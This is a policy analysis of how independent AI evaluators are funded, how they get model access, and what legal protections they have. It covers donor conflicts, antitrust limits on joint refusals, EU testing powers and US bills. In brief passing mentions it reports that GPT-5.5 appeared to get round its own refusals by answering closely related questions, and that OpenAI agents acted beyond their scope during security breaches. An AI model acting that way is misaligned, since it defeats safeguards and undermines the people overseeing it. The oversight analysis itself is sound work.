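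Buck nevertheless thinks that assessors should plausibly try to get governments and others to accept scores that assume the worst. Such scores also conflict less with best estimates than they seem to, because a developer's refusal to share evidence is informative. Suppose that a third of developers deserve a score of 80 for their safeguards, a third 50 and a third 20. An assessor who gives the average score of 50 to every developer that withholds its evidence rewards the worst for secrecy. But if developers can choose freely, those that deserve 80 will disclose. The average for the rest is then 35, so those that deserve 50 will disclose too. Only those that deserve 20 have a reason to stay silent, so the best estimate for a silent developer is 20.

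Some developers have honest security reasons for silence, so 20 is too harsh. Suppose that three in ten developers at each level would withhold the evidence whatever it showed, and that all the others disclose unless silence raises their score. The best estimate for a silent developer is then

(0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 1 × 20) / 1.6 = 37

An honest estimate already marks a developer down for secrecy, to 13 points below the average of 50. This is still unfair to a good developer with a real secret, whose engineers know their developer deserves 80. To address this, an assessor could publish both the score the evidence supports and its best estimate, and explain that the developer could close the gap by disclosing more.

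Scores also make companies easier to compare, which can discourage them from sharing anything. Buck notes that METR deliberately made comparison very hard in its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which four developers had opened their internal systems. METR would probably have struggled to get the same cooperation for a ranking. Organisations that don't depend on access are better placed to do the scoring. Buck says that Redwood mostly doesn't depend on it, and that losing access would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. METR and Transluce could publish records of what developers had refused them, and others could use those records to produce scores.

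### Why evaluators might not stand together

Access is scarce, and the organisations with the least of it have the most to gain by taking another evaluator's place. A new evaluator with no developer to work with can establish its reputation with one appointment, and it gains little from a pact that protects access it doesn't yet have. A group of five people with six months' funding might find such an offer harder to turn down than METR would.

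Accenture is a more serious problem for any pact. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture also helps companies and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. A large customer may also trust a familiar consulting firm more than an unfamiliar nonprofit. If Accenture is certain to accept, the critic is in the situation shown in the last row of the table. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

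One remedy is to have someone other than developers decide which evaluators are credible. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Accreditation could stop a developer from replacing a critic with an unqualified firm, but not with Accenture, which would presumably qualify.

Evaluators also disagree about which risks matter. SecureBio works on biological threats and METR on loss of control, while other members of the Forum, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, come from civil liberties work. An organisation might reasonably refuse to give up its own access to support another member's objection that it thinks is mistaken. Some people worried about extinction doubt the value of evaluations altogether. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations have ended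 up helping the AI companies, a view that presumably leaves little reason for a pact to preserve access.

Evaluators would find it easier to keep a pact about working conditions than one about verdicts. Members could decline to replace an evaluator that a developer had punished for publishing, even if they disagreed with what it published. Somebody would have to judge whether the developer had retaliated or had dropped the evaluator for poor work, because otherwise the pact would also protect incompetent evaluators.

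The founders' closeness may make them more loyal to one another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that the same names appear on different members' boards and staff. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Many members also belong to a wider network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. Close ties make it easier to trust a promise not to take a colleague's place, but they also let a developer portray a joint refusal as the work of a clique, which would make an outside replacement look more independent.

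### Competition law on joint refusals

Evaluators who agree with each other not to work for a developer could also break competition law. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused new appointments to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Court treated the boycott as price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its purpose. In 1978 it had rejected an engineering society's claim that price competition would endanger public safety. An agreement among evaluators on minimum fees would therefore be very risky.

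A joint demand for publication rights or better access is harder to judge. An evaluator that takes no payment isn't fixing a price, and when a joint refusal isn't about price, courts usually weigh its harms and benefits. Evaluators could still lose under this more flexible test. The Supreme Court used it in 1986 to rule against dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, although the dentists said they were protecting patients. In 1982, however, the Court protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand racial equality, because their aim was political. Evaluators seeking openness for the public's sake could cite that case, but a developer would answer that they were suppliers seeking better terms for themselves, like the lawyers.

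American law is fairly settled on joint demands about fees but much less settled on joint demands about safety. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it can exempt those that pass benefits on to consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary.

Evaluators can get some of the effect of a pact in safer ways. American law generally lets a single organisation choose whom it works with and announce its conditions in advance. If METR, Apollo and Transluce each independently adopted and announced a policy of never replacing an evaluator that a developer had punished for publishing, a developer would face much the same obstacle as under a pact. They would have to be careful about discussing the policy at Forum meetings, since a court might infer an agreement from talks followed by matching announcements. Evaluators can more safely lobby together for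 a legal right of access, because American law strongly protects joint lobbying.

The same rules restrict developers. If several of them agreed to shut out an evaluator that had criticised one of them, they would risk a boycott case themselves. However, the law doesn't stop each company from deciding separately to shut the evaluator out.

### What the government institutes coordinate

Government institutes have their own association, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists the members as the European Union, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The document, completed in July, was the network's first best-practice guidance, and the members wrote it partly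 to support outside evaluators.

The network mainly coordinates methods. In an earlier summary, AISI reported that members agreed evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, and that others should in principle be able to repeat it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), adds that evaluators should explain a test's purpose and the settings to which its results apply. This guidance can make results from different countries easier to compare, but it doesn't give any institute a right to access models.

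Governments have sometimes worked against one another on access. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, although both countries belong to the network. NIST (2026) had already said in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests.

Members could make exclusion less harmful by agreeing that any institute with early access would share its findings with the rest. A developer that shut out AISI after a critical report would then gain little, because AISI would still learn what CAISI had found. But the White House wanted time to secure American systems first, so it would probably object to sharing a list of those systems' weaknesses.

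## Who pays evaluators and what funders can protect

An evaluator that quarrels with a developer can lose income, access to models, or both. Donors can replace the income, but they can't supply an unreleased model, because only the developer has it.

A funder can reduce c, the evaluator's own losses in the rule for choosing. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example treats those losses as equivalent to 0.10H, on top of the 0.15H that its future access is worth. If speaking out adds 50 percentage points to the risk of losing access, the confidence it needs before criticising the developer in public is

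0.5 × (0.15 + 0.10) / 0.20 = 62.5%

A funder that promises to cover those losses in full lowers the threshold to 37.5%. More money for the same purpose can't lower it further.

METR's experience suggests that the fear of losing access is strong even when no income is at stake. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it admitted to leaving some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report. It said these claims were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, so a careful editor might have cut them anyway.

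### Where five evaluators get their money

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as well as The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In an earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from developers' employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all such gifts. It earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office, and it lists the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. The institute planned to have METR review the Mythos 5 incident independently, so METR would be judging one of its own funders.

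METR also uses "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small units of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. If a model is already on sale, a donor could replace the free tokens by paying the list price. A donor can't do this for an unreleased model because nobody sells tokens for it.

Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees. In 2025, unrestricted donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, after receiving almost a third of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI's main competitor. Few organisations would volunteer such an awkward figure, and disclosing it lets readers take the donations into account.

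SecureBio has two divisions, one that evaluates AI models and one that looks for new diseases in wastewater and nasal swabs. Developers usually pay for its evaluations, as OpenAI did for one of GPT-5.5. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave the disease division $17.2 million. That is almost twice what Longterm Wiki counts from Coefficient Giving, about $9.4 million. Coefficient Giving is a large grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. SecureBio also receives government money from the European AI Office and CAISI (SecureBio, 2026).

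The Foundation is not very separate from the company. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), only two of its 11 board members do not also sit on the company's board. However, SecureBio published serious criticism of GPT-5.5 in April, while its grant was still pending. On several benchmarks, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then supplied the information by answering a closely related one. SecureBio still got the grant, which is better evidence of independence than any written policy, though it is a single case. One of the people who arranged the grant thinks the greater danger is that evaluators slowly become more generous without anyone asking them to.

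Apollo Research argues that developers should pay evaluators fairly, as in older industries, and generally asks for the market rate. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social mission alongside profit. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and began building tools to monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. One of its three directors is a "mission director", who is independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission first. The other two could presumably outvote that person. Most of the models Apollo has assessed came from OpenAI, so it would probably lose fees as well as access if that relationship ended.

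### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

Goodfire is a commercial company whose investors include Anthropic. It announced its Series B, a second large funding round, in February 2026. On November 16, the day OpenAI announced its four pilots, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of the assessors. Altman had spoken to Goodfire several times while his staff were trying to understand that summer's security breaches. A follow-up, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, describes the talks as being about "a possible acquisition or partnership".

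Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. Mowshowitz, who relays this, thinks its pilot looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but its owners could change their minds, and they have far more to lose from offending a possible buyer than a nonprofit has from losing a fee. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might benefit if Goodfire embarrassed it. Readers can't assume that these opposing interests cancel out. The conflict would matter more if Goodfire were publicly judging OpenAI's safety, but its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers.

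### What the written rules leave out

The table compares the five organisations' rules. A dash marks a rule that is unclear.

| | Payments from developers | Equity and staff conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses company money and gifts "made by or at the direction of" developers' employees; accepts free tokens | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
| Transluce | May accept them, but must disclose the share of revenue and any paid evaluation; had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 | Holds no equity in developers; excludes staff who work for the developer under evaluation or have a significant financial interest in it |
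| SecureBio | Accepts payment for evaluations | Gives its two divisions separate leadership and budgets |
| Apollo Research | Asks for market rates; refuses pay "contingent upon the outcome"; takes no other grants or investments from developers it evaluates | Excludes staff with a financial interest in the developer |
| Goodfire | – | – |

Some of these rules have gaps. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the donor worked there when making the gift. A donor who left Anthropic a month before giving, and still owns millions of dollars of its shares, would not be counted in the 32%.

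Apollo Research published *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) two months before it announced its monitoring business, and the norms don't mention product sales. Apollo says it will give priority to customers who lead in developing or using AI agents. If OpenAI became a customer, Apollo could lose a second contract with it after a critical report.

A cap on income from developers would be stricter than disclosure. *We are committed to transparency*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, caps the organisation's income from developers at 10% of its annual revenue, including money from charities that act on a developer's behalf. If the OpenAI Foundation counted as such a charity, an organisation that received $17.2 million from it in one year would need total revenue of at least $172 million to stay within the same cap.

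FAR.AI also promises never to sign an agreement that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on publicly available models. This promise may protect dissent more than the cap does. FAR.AI accepts that secrecy agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models, but a developer that stopped working with FAR.AI could not prevent it from criticising the model after its release.

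### A small nonprofit after a dispute

A hypothetical nonprofit has eight staff, the number Apollo Research had at its launch in 2023. It spends $2.2 million a year, about the size of the later $2,178,700 grant in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. The remaining figures are invented. One developer pays the nonprofit $500,000 a year for a project and gives it computing credits worth $600,000. The nonprofit publishes a harsh report, and the developer ends both.

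The nonprofit used half of the credits to test unreleased models, which it can no longer do at any price. It used the other half, worth $300,000, for research on models already on sale, and it needs to replace that amount. If it keeps all its staff, the shortfall is $800,000 a year, or about $67,000 a month.

| Protection | Time it covers |
|---|---|
| Reserve equal to three months' spending ($550,000) | 8 months |
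| Reserve equal to six months' spending ($1.1 million) | 16 months |
| The same reserve after $400,000 in legal costs | 10 months |
| Funder's guarantee of $800,000 | 12 months |
| Six-month reserve and guarantee together | 28 months |

A reserve has to cover every other emergency too, so a cautious director might hesitate to risk it on one report. The director could not spend a guarantee on anything else, so they would have less reason to hold back. Guarantees would also be fairly cheap. If a funder gave guarantees to ten such nonprofits, and each had a 10% chance of needing the money in a given year, the expected cost would be $800,000 a year, compared with Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research.

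The funder should pay the nonprofit evaluator if the developer ends their arrangement soon after a critical report, whether or not the funder agrees with the report. Otherwise the evaluator would have to worry about the funder's opinion as well as the developer's. An evaluator whose contract was about to lapse anyway might be tempted to publish a harsh report to collect another year's income, so the funder could cover 80% of the loss instead of all of it.

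No funder appears to have publicly promised to support an evaluator that loses its access, although the AI Evaluator Forum asked for similar protection in its letter. A large, unconditional grant gives much the same protection if it runs for several years and the funder doesn't expect work on unreleased models in return. But the funder may not renew the grant if it valued the evaluator mainly for its access.

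Even a generous guarantee might not keep an evaluator's staff. METR hires people who could earn much more working for developers, and Barnes described recruitment as the main constraint on METR's growth. Some of its staff presumably joined to study models that nobody else outside the companies could see.

### Paying for more than lost income

Funders can also reduce A, the value of the access itself, by paying for useful work that evaluators can do without it. If tests of released models would avert a third as much harm as pre-release access, an evaluator with money for such tests loses 0.10H instead of 0.15H when a developer ends its access. If the funder also covers the evaluator's own losses, the confidence threshold falls from 37.5% to 25%.

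Incident investigations are a good use for this money, because much of the evidence may lie outside the developer, as with the posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German website. Transluce says it will keep investing in incident investigations and fully public research alongside its work inside companies. But money doesn't always secure access to the evidence. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, credits Coefficient Giving's grant with building Redwood, which OpenAI called on after the Hugging Face attack, but Redwood still needed OpenAI's invitation to read the agents' reasoning.

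Legal help would be most valuable to the smallest evaluators. METR could hire Neal & Leroy to negotiate with four developers at once, while an eight-person group might sign whatever a developer's lawyers sent. A shared legal fund could pay for that negotiation and for defence against a lawsuit. In the example above, $400,000 in legal costs used up six months of the nonprofit's protection, and would have done so even if the nonprofit won.

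Funders could also make grants conditional on a right to publish. An evaluator could then truthfully tell a developer that it can't accept a veto, which is easier than refusing one by choice. FAR.AI has already turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. But a strict condition would have prevented METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic, which was subject to a veto that Anthropic never used. Funders could instead insist that evaluators always be free to say that a developer blocked a report. This would still rule out the worst contracts, including any that are themselves secret.

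### Funders with a stake in AI

Much of the money that could protect critics of AI companies comes, or will soon come, from people who own part of those companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan points out that this forecast depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

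Coefficient Giving has AI investments. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that some of the proceeds will pay for mosquito nets. Coefficient Giving also has a personal link to Anthropic through its former co-leader, Holden Karnofsky.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about oil companies if their investors funded a charity, the charity set up the companies' inspectors, and staff moved freely among the companies, the charity and the inspectors. His example of such movement in AI is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. METR tests for conflicts of interest by asking whether full disclosure would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially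 less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole network of donors and evaluators, and doubts that it passes. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees does not cover a foundation whose wealth depends on AI shares.

Defenders reply that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, so they no longer profit personally. But a foundation that holds AI shares can still give away more when they rise, and its staff may sincerely believe that the extra grants will save lives. An evaluator that found a fault serious enough to delay a developer's stock market listing would reduce its own funder's budget. The United Nations has had a similar problem with an AI panel. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) found that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it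 assessed.

None of this shows that a donor has suppressed a finding, and many of these donors give to evaluators because they are worried about AI. The timing of the money may be a bigger problem than the donors' motives. A serious accident would probably lower the value of AI companies, so foundations that depend on their shares would have less to give just when evaluators needed to investigate it. Funders could avoid this by selling shares early and paying several years of a grant in advance. Evaluators can also raise money from foundations whose fortunes did not come from AI, as METR has done with older foundations such as Pew and Packard.

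### A common fund paid by developers

Developers could pay for evaluation without choosing who gets the money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. By their figures, the 0.05% would come to between $10 million and $50 million, close to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees.

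An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Since the Forum belongs to the developers, the fund's independence would depend largely on who appointed the nonprofit's board and whether the developers could replace it. The proposal calls for clear eligibility standards, such as a record of testing models and good security, which would make it harder for the board to reject a critic without giving a reason.

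The fund would greatly weaken one developer's financial power over one evaluator. Suppose that five developers each pay in $20 million a year, and that an evaluator receives $2 million of the total. If one developer leaves in anger over the evaluator's report and the fund cuts every grant equally, the evaluator loses 20%, or $400,000. Under a direct contract with that developer, it would have lost all $2 million. But the other evaluators would lose $19.6 million because of a report they did not write, and some might press their colleague to be more tactful in future reports. Requiring developers to give several years' notice before leaving would reduce that pressure.

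A single fund creates a new danger, because an evaluator that offends the fund's managers has few other sources of money. An evaluator with five separate customers can lose one and survive. The managers might also avoid controversial evaluators to keep contributors happy, even if no developer complains. Philanthropic funders would therefore need to keep supporting evaluators directly even if the fund worked well.

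Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors who work with a single developer, so that they don't grow too close to it. But rotation can make dissent less effective, because a developer that dislikes its assessor can answer slowly and wait for the next one. A new assessor would also lack the private material that an evaluator such as METR keeps from one review to the next.

The fund would not control access to models. A developer could pay its full contribution, let the fund choose the assessor, and still give a critic two days with a model instead of three weeks. The proposal includes a protected channel for reporting interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a nonprofit that depends on developers' contributions is poorly placed to punish them. It could publish the complaint or refuse to send a replacement assessor, but it would need an enforceable contract or a law to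 make a developer restore access.

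## Laws and bills that would give evaluators access by right

A law could make a developer let a critic back in, which donors can't do. How well it would protect dissent depends on who chooses the evaluator, who can end its access, who controls publication, and what happens to a developer that punishes criticism. The European Union has a strong right of access in force, but it belongs to the regulator, which decides whom to send. The United States had nothing comparable at the start of December 2026, although members of Congress had put forward three proposals.

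### The European Commission's experts

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission test general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the two grounds for testing. The Commission can check whether a developer is meeting its legal duties if the documents the developer supplied don't settle the matter. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are dangers serious enough to affect the whole Union, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, a developer can be fined for failing to provide access. The maximum fine under the Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

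The Act left the depth of these tests vague, and the Commission adopted more detailed rules on July 20, 2026. They took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the test, and the Commission can make it stop logging what the testers do. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported the power over logs because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's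 behaviour to them.

On paper, this is far more than OpenAI offered its four assessors in November. The Commission also chooses the experts, through an open call, from a standing list or from the scientific panel. A developer can object that an expert isn't independent or competent, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection proves this "manifestly and unequivocally". A company that merely dislikes an expert's past reports would have trouble meeting that standard.

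The rules are less helpful to the evaluators who already know the most about these models. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contract the expert had with any developer in the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all had such contracts in 2026. The Commission would lose much of the available experience if it treated these contracts as disqualifying, but if it overlooked them, it might appoint an expert who could still lose a lot of future work with developers. For example, Apollo could gain access to one OpenAI model by right, and the rules on experts would not stop OpenAI from no longer inviting it to test the next six.

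Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, proposed a compromise that would let people move straight from a developer into an evaluator's role until August 2028, because qualified candidates are so scarce. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the preceding 12 months would exclude them. He also wanted to bar experts from taking jobs with developers for a year after serving, since experts hoping for a job could soften their reports. The final rules require a declaration of interests, which the draft did not, but their article on experts contains no ban on later employment.

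The experts' main problem is that they must protect business secrets and other confidential information, under both the AI Act and the professional secrecy clause in the EU's founding treaty. Uuk asked the Commission to publish a redacted summary of each evaluation's findings, but the final chapter on evaluations includes no such duty. An expert who found a serious fault could therefore tell the Commission but probably not the public. The objection would be private, but the Commission can do much more about it than a product manager can. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

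The Commission may also get access late, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 92 might therefore be hard to apply to a model that a company runs only internally.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with evaluators that developers choose themselves. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

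Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models before release, in addition to their own tests. The Code lets a developer skip the outside test only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Because the developer does the searching, it can pass over a known critic without breaking the Code, as long as it finds another qualified evaluator.

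The Code protects critics better once a model is on sale. Signatories should then give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing the model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators behave responsibly. Signatories may normally delay publication for up to 30 business days after learning of a finding. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 had no deadline for its approval.

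This is the clearest written protection for dissent in any of these instruments, but it covers only part of what an evaluator fears. A company would break the promise by closing a critic's account or suing the critic, though probably not by failing to invite the critic to test its next unreleased model. The critic would also find it very hard to prove why the invitation never came.

### California and New York

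California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

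New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Neither law, as enacted, gives outside evaluators a right to see anything.

California protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Neither the law nor OpenAI's own policy clearly protects an employee who takes the same concern to METR. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, a law that also protected reports to approved evaluators might help METR learn more about the company than a right to inspect another document would.

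### The White House Accord

Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary, and its promise of outside scrutiny had no date until December, when the president's AI task force gave developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

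On this schedule, the companies will sign contracts with auditors before anyone has set the standards that the auditors will presumably want to apply. The companies choose the auditors, and the Accord carries no legal penalty for dropping one.

The deadline may still have given evaluators some temporary bargaining power. Six large companies needed auditors within four weeks, and few organisations could do the work. Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI in the same week, when losing an assessor would have been particularly inconvenient. But OpenAI could name three other assessors, and a company with none could hire an accounting or consulting firm.

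Even before the Accord, many campaigners thought voluntary promises would not be enough. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined organisations including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI in a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits. They objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". FAR.AI tests models itself, so at least one evaluator was willing to ask publicly for a law binding the companies whose models it studies.

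### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original bill, which went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, had not formally joined the new one by December 4. The terms described here come from the July bill, and the revision may change them.

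The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department if, over the previous three years, the developer had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would get timely access, on request, to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. It would review models the company used only internally as well as those it sold.

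The developer would choose the verifier, and the verification rules in the July bill would not stop it from dismissing a verifier that had criticised it. But it would then have to hire another licensed organisation, whereas under the voluntary arrangements a developer can respond to criticism by having no outside evaluator at all.

At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone it down before the government saw it. If the verifier later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report the change. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. Such a duty makes it easier for a verifier to decide whether to speak, because it can tell an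 angry developer that the law required it to.

The public would see only a summary and a redacted copy, which the developer would publish within 30 days. The developer could remove trade secrets and details of its safeguards, among other things, but it would have to describe and justify what it removed. The department could review a redaction that an attorney general considered too broad. A verifier would also have to describe any material limit on its access. In the voluntary agreements of 2026, Apollo and Transluce had to negotiate for the right to describe such limits.

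The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier that suppressed a finding to keep a client could therefore lose its whole business.

The bill would also make licensed verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. This might attract cautious firms to the work, but it would protect a verifier that kept quiet as well as one that gave a warning. It might not protect a verifier from a developer that sued over sales lost after a warning, since no catastrophe would have happened.

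A developer that refused access could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. That would be a serious loss for the smallest company covered, which has revenue of about $4.6 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would owe less than 1% of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion, about as much as four years of the American penalty at the maximum rate.

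### Government evaluators and a licence to release

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals. It had one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, and existed only as a discussion draft. Its sponsors say it would impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

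Under the bill, a developer couldn't expel a government evaluator for an unwelcome finding, but the evaluator's superiors could still withhold it. This is a realistic worry because the bill relies on CAISI, which had stopped publishing its evaluations by August 2026. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to start, and models may be far more capable by then.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require government approval before an advanced model is released, and independent organisations would do the testing. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called for a law to place "truly independent monitors" inside every AI company. Those monitors would have considerable influence if the government refused to approve a model that they had not been able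 to examine properly.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, was weaker. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Without licensing, a developer would be freer to replace a demanding evaluator with a more lenient one. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

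The table covers the laws and bills whose terms on the four questions are clear enough to compare. A dash marks an unclear term. None of the American bills had become law by December 4, 2026.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can end its access | Who controls publication | What happens to a developer that punishes dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission; experts must protect confidential information | A fine if it refuses access; nothing if it stops inviting the expert to other work |
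| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer | For released models, the evaluator, usually after 30 business days at most | It breaks a promise if it retaliates over tests of released models |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | Whoever the contract names | Nothing |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | – | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer, which must then hire another | The developer publishes a redacted copy; the government gets the original | Up to $1 million a day if it refuses access; nothing specific for changing verifiers |
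| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government | The government | – | Civil penalties for breaking the Act's rules |

### How much a guaranteed successor is worth

A law can make dissent cheaper without guaranteeing any particular evaluator its place. In the invented example from the rule for choosing, an evaluator that lost access to a developer gave up 0.15H, where H is the harm at stake in a bad release. Suppose that the law requires the developer to hire a licensed successor with equally good access, and that the successor can avert 80% as much harm. The loss to the world then falls to 0.03H. If speaking still adds 50 percentage points to the risk of dismissal, the confidence the evaluator needs is

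0.5 × 0.03 / 0.20 = 7.5%

compared with 37.5% before. But the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work for a fee, and a successor does nothing for the income of the organisation it replaces. If the evaluator counts its own losses as equivalent to 0.10H, the threshold is

0.5 × (0.03 + 0.10) / 0.20 = 32.5%

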